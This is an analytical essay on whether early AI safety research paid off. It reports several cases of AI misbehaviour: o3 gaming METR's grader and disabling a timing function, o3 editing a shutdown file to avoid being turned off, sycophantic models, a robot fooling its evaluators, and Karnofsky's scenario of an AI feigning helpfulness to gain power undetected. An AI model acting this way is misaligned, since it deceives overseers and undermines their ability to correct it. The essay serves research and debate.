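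Sinick reversed his view of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, after reading most of it. At first he thought its authors had been almost certain to fail, since the oldest was about 31 and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that people replace scarce resources with other ones. He noted that MIRI's team was similarly young and inexperienced, and considered the matter settled. When Muehlhauser asked whether they really had missed the point, Sinick read the book and found that it discussed substitution at length. Its main claim was also conditional: if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. He concluded that both critics and admirers had misrepresented a careful book, which he would have counted as a failure if he had scored it by reputation.

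Sinick learned little from other cases. Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power estimated one accident that damaged the reactor core in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 years of operation. If the estimate was right, the chance of such an accident by then was only about 2.5%, but the study didn't cover the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island. Sinick also couldn't tell whether China's one-child policy had done more good or harm, partly because fertility had already fallen steeply in the 1970s.

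The most encouraging example comes from Lant Pritchett, who told GiveWell that a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation influenced most of the people who led India's recovery from its 1991 financial crisis. He said the think tank had seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, and he estimated its eventual benefit in the trillions of dollars. If he was right, it is a good example of the general capacity Ord wanted people to build. But the story is unconfirmed, since Pritchett knew it from people involved and could not name a paper about it.

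### Szilárd's patent

Sinick had quickly dismissed Szilárd. He thought it obvious that a concentrated source of energy could be a weapon and that a Jewish refugee would want to keep it from the Nazis. In 2015, MIRI researcher Katja Grace wrote a 72-page study of Szilárd. According to MIRI's *New report* on her findings, Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that these bombs could matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

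Szilárd patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon, and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. Grace couldn't establish whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but he achieved neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, from April 2014, the historian of nuclear secrecy says Szilárd never thought a patent would stop the Germans. He hoped the officials who had to examine it would fund his research, but they didn't.

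They had good reason to refuse. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, until late 1938, so Szilárd had no working reaction to build on. In the patent's main example, which Wellerstein describes on his blog, Restricted Data, a carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of bound neutrons and releases a single one, and a beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and releases a pair. Each reaction leads to just one more, but in a bomb each has to lead to more than one, on average. If each leads to two, eighty doublings turn one reaction into about 10^24.

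Szilárd also suggested that some element might release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but he didn't know which. He designed parts of a reactor without knowing what would fuel it. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that it was reasonable to ignore it. A commenter on the blog thought this too harsh, because the physicist Ernest Rutherford had proposed paired neutrons as early as 1920.

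Szilárd's years of thought did prepare him for the discovery of fission. When he heard about it in January 1939, he knew at once to ask whether each fission released more than one neutron on average. His experiment showed that fission does release neutrons. His general condition for a chain reaction still applied, but his work on particular elements was useless. This partly supports MIRI's preference for problems that don't depend on an AGI's design. But Szilárd was five years ahead rather than several decades, and he could draw on one of the world's most active sciences.

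### The campaign for secrecy

Szilárd also tried to stop physicists from publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. Szilárd predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late.

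After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again with nearly the same plan. This time physicists would also send their papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay publishing them. By early April 1939 he and his friends had won over a rival group in Washington and leading British physicists. Niels Bohr doubted that a secret so widely known could be kept, but agreed to the plan. Enrico Fermi, who had first answered "Nuts!", reluctantly held back his own results.

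The plan failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's group was working on the same question. In February Szilárd had written to Joliot that he might later send a cable about secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French published their first result. When the request arrived, they refused it because they believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to rivals, and trusted a mistaken news report that an American group had already published the main discovery.

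They also knew of only two refugees behind the plan, neither prominent at Columbia University, where Fermi worked. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. This lends some support to Ord's advice to build influence early, since Szilárd had a plan ready four years ahead but lacked the standing to get people to follow it.

On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

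Weart shows that the secrecy effort revived in 1940 and was more successful, although in MIRI's account it had largely ended by then. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. At Szilárd's urging, a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. By that summer, another physicist had persuaded American journals to send him all fission papers before publication.

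Grace concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project on average, though perhaps without much effect on the outcome, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The campaign may have been a sensible precaution even if it made no difference, but its results make it hard to call it a success. It was also a late effort, since nearly everything that worked happened after physicists knew about fission.

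Szilárd and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt may have mattered even less. It led to a committee on uranium, but Wellerstein traces the bomb programme to a 1941 British report that persuaded Vannevar Bush, a powerful American science administrator. He thinks Szilárd's campaign for secrecy had a more lasting effect, because physicists' review of papers gradually turned into military secrecy. The people who created that system expected it to be temporary.

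### Asilomar and the case for waiting

Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to set safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the biologists acted quickly on an immediate concern, though people often cite the meeting as a case in which scientists foresaw a danger and acted early.

In 1972 Paul Berg of Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from a common gut bacterium. He meant to put the combined DNA into the bacterium but held off after a colleague objected. In June 1973 researchers presented a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. A committee led by Berg called for a pause on some experiments in July 1974, and every laboratory observed it. The conference ended the pause and recommended safety rules, which became a condition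 of American government funding.

The whole response was complete about twenty months after the new method appeared. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off. Scientists noticed a problem, stopped work and agreed on rules without a generation of earlier theory to draw on, so Asilomar is better evidence for waiting than for acting decades ahead.

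These scientists had advantages that AI developers may lack. Their field was small, many of its leading figures were worried, and one agency provided most of the funding. Martin Rees, an astronomer who writes about such risks, suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement harder today. Grace also records that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe.

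No one found out whether the rules were good enough, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the study says that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. The rules did improve general laboratory safety, but the bacteria that researchers had weakened as a precaution were hardier than the researchers believed.

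Grace gives an example of how much the size of the danger matters. In it, a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures prevent half the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

### Six criteria for a fair comparison

To judge which cases resemble AI safety, Grace talked to Alexander Berger of GiveWell about what made such work look unpromising to him. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* uses the resulting six criteria:

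- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Few respected scientists are concerned.
- The prediction is complex, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The solution is narrow, with little value if the danger never appears.
- People get little feedback on whether their work is helping.
- They begin at least fifteen years before they expect the danger.

The second and third columns below follow the judgments of AI Impacts and Grace. The last column applies the same criteria to MIRI's theoretical work, using Grace's comparisons with AI safety where they fit.

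| Criterion | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Asilomar, 1975 | MIRI's theory, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of danger | Fairly | Partly, since natural germs posed similar risks | Yes |
| Low scientific concern | Yes, for about five years | No | Mostly, with exceptions such as Russell |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow solution | Mostly | Mostly, apart from laboratory safety | Partly, since decision theory has other uses |
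| Little feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes on the danger, less on the mathematics |
| Fifteen years ahead | Perhaps | No | Yes, by the median forecasts of the time |

MIRI's work fits the description well, though not perfectly. Its researchers could check a proof and learn from a failed one, as they did with the suspend button, but they couldn't check whether a correct theorem would help anyone build a safe machine. Szilárd less clearly meets the last criterion because nobody knows when he expected a bomb. AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected it to be at least fifteen years away, while Wellerstein isn't sure how concrete the threat seemed to Szilárd in 1934.

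Few successful projects meet all six criteria. Either such projects usually fail or people rarely attempt them, and only the first would be bad news for AI safety. AI Impacts wanted to find out which was true, but its page so far covers only how well the cases fit the criteria. Of the four examples it lists, three are Szilárd's actions on nuclear weapons, and the fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that burn indefinitely. A novel is not really a narrow solution, and Wells may not have meant to prevent anything.

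The sample is therefore little more than one man, and his failures are very weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed in general. Suppose one person thinks they succeed half the time and another thinks they succeed a tenth of the time. A single failure has a 50% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, so it should shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.8. Counting his patent, secrecy campaign and letter as three separate failures would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all three involved the same man, the same danger and the same war.

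Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases in which someone foresaw a problem many years ahead and did something useful about it, but he offered few examples. Planners at the end of the Second World War expected rockets with nuclear warheads but did little except invest in the technology. Bohr, Bush and Szilárd foresaw a nuclear arms race, and Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb, but governments abandoned the idea as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

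### Famous cases and forgotten ones

A reader of Sinick's list made a more basic objection, that many of the cases are famous because someone was right or had a large effect, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list is almost meaningless. The reader allowed that differences between the successes and failures might still be interesting. Sinick thought the objection too strong and said he wasn't simply counting.

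If successful efforts are more likely to become famous, the true record is worse than the list suggests. Commenters added failures that few people would think to list, such as the bunkers Albania built against an invasion that never came, which cost about twice as much as France's Maginot Line. Some successes also go unnoticed. When people prevent a disaster completely, others may conclude that there was never any danger, and a think tank that quietly trains the right officials may leave no papers behind.

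The criteria also create a bias against successful campaigns. Once an early campaign persuades leading scientists, it no longer meets the condition of low scientific concern, so a researcher who classifies it by its later years will exclude it.

### Scoring old forecasts

After he moved to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried a broader approach. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, rather than the few successes that believers in long-range forecasting usually cite or the few failures that skeptics cite. He also commissioned a new study of such collections, but learned little about the forecasts' accuracy.

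Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Without that, it is hard to judge a forecaster who was right half the time, which is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. It was also hard to tell whether a correct forecast was impressive, because few studies compared forecasts with a simple method such as extending the existing trend. Most forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

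The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems and included some 25-year forecasts. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due. His "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. People sometimes cite them to show that experts' accuracy declines toward chance five years out, but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected.

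Neither side of the 2013–2016 debate could therefore look up how often people are right about events decades away. Even a good record of forecasts would have answered only part of Aaronson's question, because someone can predict an event correctly without knowing how to improve its outcome. The sceptics' best evidence is about feedback. Sinick noted from Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* that weather forecasters, who can test their methods every day, have become good at estimating their own uncertainty. Attempts to predict earthquakes more precisely than a simple statistical law have generally done worse than the law. Work on a distant, one-time event is more like earthquake prediction than weather forecasting.

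### Newer work on the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that study nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that critics of the comparison put too much weight on the differences between the two technologies. Even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons, researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, or take ambitious proposals more seriously because governments once considered similar ones.

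Her argument is a good defence of studying such cases, but it doesn't show how often early action works. Estimating that requires many cases that resemble AI safety in the relevant ways. Hatz reports that the researchers share this worry, since they have only one nuclear history and can't rerun it with a different choice.

A single case can still undermine a plan that depends on something never going wrong. In a 2022 study that Hatz discusses, Ord looked at how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. He used this history to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before developers build powerful AI. He expected key ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, so the leading team would have very little time for safety research.

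This is compatible with his 2014 advice to move most specific research to later decades, not to the last few months. It also doesn't show that work in 2014 would have been useful. But anyone who plans to use a long lead at the end for safety research has to explain how they would protect it better than a wartime government did.

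## Evidence from what became of the early research and the people it drew in

The historical cases are few and only partly resemble AI safety. But people now know the general design of the leading AI systems, so the research of 2013–2016 can be judged by its own results. Soares expected the basic ideas of MIRI's theory to be useful whatever AGI looked like, which was the boldest claim made for any of this research. Outsiders also examined the theory more closely than any other early work.

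### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, it asked for five of the institute's best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, divided four of the results among themselves so that two advisers reviewed each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. MIRI had asked to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer.

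The reviewers mostly found the work technically demanding but unimpressive, though one paper, on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself, impressed its reviewer. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

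The advisers were not neutral, since all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main case for experiments on existing systems. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. The prediction came true, but this doesn't show whether MIRI had made progress, because MIRI expected the same reaction either way. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the four.

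In 2017, Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help the builders of the first advanced AI if people did little other alignment research. He halved this to 10% because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest example he found was AIXI, which two accomplished researchers had told him was a useful source of inspiration.

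Soares answered that small decisions early in a design can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes. Dewey nevertheless wanted MIRI's theoretical work to continue at about its existing size, because it might turn out to matter and hardly anyone else would do it.

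### Logical induction

The confidential result became *Logical Induction* (2016), the programme's best-known theorem. It concerns logical uncertainty, one of the six topics on MIRI's agenda. Logical uncertainty covers questions such as how likely it is that a digit of pi nobody has computed is a 7.

The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If statements of some kind keep turning out true while their shares sell for 60 cents, a trader who notices can keep buying them and make unlimited money. MIRI's algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient method and a limited tolerance for losses can do this. It therefore learns to give each possible value of a digit of pi a probability of about 10%, if the digits show no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. If there is such a pattern, the algorithm often learns it long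 before it could check the individual statements.

In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two, perhaps three. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, citing a very favourable review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it was the high point of the programme's published work.

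Scott Garrabrant, the head of MIRI's agent foundations team, predicted how much progress the team would make on each topic in 2018 and then graded the results. *2018 in review* (MIRI, 2019) gives his scores, where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Topic | Predicted | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling a world that contains the machine | 3 | 1 |
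| Trusting a smarter successor or helper | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping parts of the machine from pursuing goals of their own | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The scores probably understate what the team did, because they cover only published work. By then MIRI was keeping most of its results secret, more than Garrabrant had expected when he made the predictions. Few organisations would publish such figures about themselves.

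### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly secret programme that looked for a way to build alignable AI without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's judgment that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. His judgment doesn't cover MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued alongside the programme.

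By January 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities because its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed before AI became smarter than people. According to *MIRI updates*, the agent foundations team left at the end of June that year. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that the team's work would yield significant results soon enough, though the announcement praised what the team had done. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily commentary on AI news. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that it also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, so that readers who don't worry about extinction will be more willing to hear MIRI's views on that risk.

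By 2024, technical research had been MIRI's main activity for eleven years. A sceptic can say that a decade of research without real systems to study produced little, as expected. Yudkowsky could answer that the research required steps that had to be done in order and would take more than a decade, and that anyone who had waited would have even less to show. The result fits both accounts, but it rules out the more hopeful idea that an early start by a small group would be enough.

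### Whether anyone uses the theory

No developer is publicly known to use the programme's theorems to train or test today's language models, and it is hard to see how one could. For example, the balancing term θ from MIRI's work on the suspend button has to be added to a utility function, and nobody has found one inside a language model.

Theorists still use the ideas. MIRI's researchers had worked on how an agent can reason about equally capable agents that are also reasoning about it. In 2015 Fallenstein and others solved one version of this problem with "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) faces a similar circularity, because its agents must predict a world containing agents that use the same method of prediction. It proves that a consistent solution exists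 and compares it with reflective oracles. The paper is an intellectual descendant of the earlier work, but it is also a theory of idealised agents.

Few people still work on the programme. A September 2025 count of safety organisations lists about 620 people in technical work, only about eight of them in groups devoted to agent foundations. Those eight don't include independent researchers, some of whom used to be on MIRI's team.

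*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field. Some of its defenders hope for a precise theory from which people could build a safe machine. Others only want researchers to be less confused, which might help them notice and fix problems in machines that someone else has built. The lack of theorems in use counts heavily against the first hope and less against the second. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, said that many of the team's ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. He was defending a request for donations and did not list the ideas.

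Sabien's broader answer is that the hard case has not arrived. In MIRI's view, a system that could end all wars or invent a cure for ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, however people built it. Deep learning makes this harder because developers grow such systems through training and don't understand in detail how they work. If so, the behavior of current models shows little about whether the theory was needed. But this argument supports MIRI's worry more than it supports MIRI's theorems. Soares had promised ideas that would apply to any design, and nobody has yet shown how to apply them to a system produced by training.

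A reader of *MIRI updates* gave a different reason to continue the work. AI might soon be able to help with the research, and people would then want to have problems ready for it. AI's success in mathematics since then has made this more plausible, at least for the problems that MIRI managed to state precisely.

### A method that developers did use

Researchers who bet on existing techniques have a clearer success. In June 2017, seven months after Christiano made his case for working on prosaic AGI, he, Jan Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a machine when nobody can write down a score for the task. It works as follows:

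1. The machine tries various actions, and a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one of each pair.
2. A second program learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a reward, *r*. It assumes that the person prefers clip A to clip B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance.
3. The machine trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, and people judge new clips as it improves.

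A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Developers have used some form of learning from human feedback ever since, including for ChatGPT.

This is safety research by people who took part in the debate of 2013–2016, and it went into systems that hundreds of millions of people use. But other researchers had already trained simpler agents from human ratings and preferences, so someone would probably have tried it on language models anyway. The method also made those models far more useful and profitable, which is one reason companies raced to build bigger ones. MIRI had wanted only work that helped with aligned systems more than with AI in general, and it is doubtful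 that this method meets that standard.

### Cheating for reward

Alexander, MIRI and Amodei's group had all warned that a machine trained to earn a score would look for ways to get the score without doing the task. The first good demonstration came almost at once, in December 2016, when OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

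METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found the same problem in 2025. It gave OpenAI's model o3 research tasks such as making a program run faster, and o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%. In one attempt, o3 found the answer that the grading program had already computed, returned it as its own, and disabled the function that made the timing accurate. On another set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the difference arose largely because o3 could see how the first set would be scored. When METR asked, o3 answered that cheating was not what people wanted, so it did not seem to have misunderstood the tasks. The newer models that Bowkis and colleagues describe still cheat on impossible coding tasks.

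So the early writers were right about the failure, and that a machine might understand the intended task and still not do it. They were less right about the form it would take. Alexander imagined a machine that seized more and more computers to store an ever larger number, while o3 only took shortcuts in the task it was given. The warnings were hardly necessary for discovering the cheating. METR came across it while measuring what models can do, and any engineer whose program returned false results would have noticed sooner or later. The early texts did provide a reason to treat scattered cases of cheating as one problem that might grow as models became more capable.

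### Resisting shutdown

The prediction about shutdown was more surprising, and so a better test of theory. MIRI argued that a machine would resist being turned off if it had a task it couldn't finish once off, even if it had no fear of death.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple arithmetic problems on a computer they could control. After the third problem, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down when it requested the next one. The model could keep working by altering the file that carried out the shutdown. Without any instruction about shutdown, o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow itself to be shut down, o3 still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100.

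Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, because the original researchers had told them both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the test with a prompt that clearly put the shutdown first, the resistance disappeared in both o3 and Google's own model.

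This supports half of the early account. The models obstructed shutdown to finish a dull task, much as the theory predicted. But they allowed it when one more sentence was added to their instructions, which a machine that simply maximised a fixed score would not do. MIRI had treated obedience to the off switch as an unsolved mathematical problem, and in this experiment clear wording was enough. A test with arithmetic problems can't show whether it would be enough for a more capable model with more at stake.

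In this case, the early work plainly shaped what followed. MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of FHI introduced the term "corrigibility" for a machine's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Anthropic uses the term in the document, published in January 2026, that describes how its Claude models should behave. A concept from the theoretical agenda has therefore reached the training of a leading language model, although the mathematics has not. Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the Palisade study, had joined MIRI's research staff in 2018.

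### Learning what people approve of

Soares had doubted in 2015 that a person with a reward button could reliably steer a much more intelligent machine. OpenAI described a small example of this problem in its blog post about the 2017 method. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging the clips think it had succeeded.

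In language models, the same weakness mostly appears as flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because the model praised and agreed with users to an absurd degree. OpenAI found that the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other training signals that limited flattery.

That year Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how common the habit was in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who talked with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. This is a problem for anyone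 who trains models on human approval, because the people giving the feedback prefer the worse behaviour.

The early writers foresaw in outline that machines might mislead their supervisors, and some of them went on to build a training method that can cause this. They expected a machine to deceive or overpower its supervisors on purpose, but a model trained on people's comparisons of answers can learn to flatter without any plan, because people choose flattering answers more often.

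### What the early writers missed

Almost nobody in the debate expected the most general AI systems to learn mainly from human-written text. Soares's diamond machine starts with raw sensor readings and has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of physics. A language model learns the word "diamond", and much of what people think and feel about diamonds, before anyone gives it a task. A language model asked to bring peace will not propose killing everyone, which was Alexander's example of how a machine might take that instruction literally.

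Clara Collier, a critic quoted in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, argues that this should have changed MIRI's conclusions. She says the most capable systems learn from writing that contains human values and ways of thinking, yet the core of MIRI's story has not changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks. Sabien replied that Yudkowsky's guesses about the route to AGI were never essential to the argument. He compared them to a chess game against the program Stockfish, where nobody can predict the moves but everyone knows Stockfish will win. He also said MIRI's expectations about deception, hacking and goals that only roughly match the intended ones were coming true.

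Another participant objected that this defends only the broad claim that powerful AI will be hard to make safe, while MIRI now says that powerful AI will very probably kill everyone. The second prediction has to depend on how the machines work. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the successful predictions. The forecast that machines will exploit their scores came true under deep learning and would probably have come true under other methods, as MIRI claimed, but it is much less than MIRI needs to support its present conclusion.

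The theorists were also mistaken about how careful developers would be. In the early years MIRI tried to show that a very intelligent machine could talk its way out of an isolated computer, because people assumed that any competent laboratory would isolate it. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and let them write and run programs. Kaj Sotala was more accurate in 2014, when he told readers of MIRI's agenda that competition would make people give machines more freedom.

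MIRI's choice of problems looks unlucky in hindsight. It had three main questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, how to keep a machine open to correction, and how to give it the right goals. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* found the most problems ready for work in the first, and MIRI did most of its work there, where progress in mathematics came most easily. The other two are the ones that turned up in language models. Dewey had noticed in 2017 that AI researchers found these two more interesting, and that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was publishing on both.

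### How much the field grew

In 2016 MIRI was the largest research group in the field, with seven research fellows. In a count from September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute alone had about 50 technical staff. The same count included roughly 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work, compared with 300 and 100 in a 2022 estimate.

These figures are rough. They cover only people at organisations with a safety programme, so they leave out many academics, and one reader pointed out that Chinese groups were missing. Another reader, from a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, said perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The count also uses each organisation's current size for every earlier year, so it overstates the early numbers and understates the growth, which comes out at 21% a year for technical staff.

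Training programmes now take in more people than worked in the field a few years ago. Estimates from spring 2026 suggest that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a safety fellowship this year, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If early field-building caused this growth, Ord's hope that one hour of it could lead to a hundred hours of later work no longer looks far-fetched.

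### Who brought them in

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) records $7.1 million in grants to 37 research teams, which was most of the money Musk had given. AI Impacts noted that the grants set off growth in small technical projects. Academic spending on technical safety rose from nothing in 2015 to about $1.2 million in 2016. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened that year, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

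MIRI's recruiting produced fewer people but some important ones. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for programmers, from which one person joined its staff and four became interns. It also paid for two people to retrain, one of whom, Carroll Wainwright, later co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Another intern that year, Evan Hubinger, was the lead author of a paper on how a trained system might develop its own goals and hide them until training was over. He later joined Anthropic, where he led experiments on that kind of deception. The early theory had drawn him into the field and given him the question he studied there. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI in its early years, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

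The same writing drew in people who went on to build AI systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find its first funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is even partly right, some of the work to build the field had the opposite of its intended effect. Open Philanthropy thought in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem and had made some of them afraid to be associated with it.

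It is harder to say how many of today's researchers would have entered the field without the early research. The number of technical staff rose slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that, as language models became impressive, which suggests that much of the growth came from interest in the models. A student who discovers in 2024 that a language model can write programs and deceive users about the results could become interested in safety without having read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

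But a field can't turn thousands of students into researchers without people to teach them. In 2026 safety organisations had plenty of junior candidates but were short of experienced ones, especially those who could supervise others. Someone who began in 2015 had a decade of experience by then, and a later surge of interest could not have produced such people any sooner. If early field-building made a lasting difference, it was probably by supplying the first mentors, founders and grant-makers. There were far fewer than 1,100 of them, and nobody has tried to estimate how many.

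### From theory to concrete projects

In July 2025 Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told Wiblin that the work had changed. For years, according to the programme's introduction, AI safety had mostly meant theorising about alignment or trying to persuade others to care, with little feedback on either. Karnofsky listed 39 projects that he wanted people to take on, many with clear goals. Most problems were now ones where "you'll know if you solved it", and a newcomer no longer had to be a theorist, mathematician or policy specialist who could work out alone what to do.

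He has a stake in the question, as he said himself, because he is married to Anthropic's president and believes that much of this work is best done at a leading company. Still, the change he describes is close to what he predicted in 2011, when he compared building safety tools early to planning Facebook before the internet. People who waited for real systems got better tools, quicker feedback and far more to do. Learning from human feedback also supports his prediction, because it came from researchers who had stopped waiting for a theory and used the machines they had.

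It also fits Ord's advice rather well. The projects arrived at about the time he had wanted more effort to move from field-building to specific research, and the shortage of senior staff suggests that the field should have done more field-building. However, Ord had assumed that AGI was distant, and the machines came sooner than in the forecasts he relied on.

Researchers may have more feedback and still have none on the most important question. In the same interview, Karnofsky said that a good strategy for an AI that wanted power would be to do nothing suspicious, be as helpful and honest as possible, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. He thought this would leave safety researchers in an almost impossible position, because they would be unlikely to have convincing evidence against a machine that never misbehaved. None of the experiments on cheating, shutdown or flattery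 would detect this strategy, since each depends on a model doing something wrong while people are watching.
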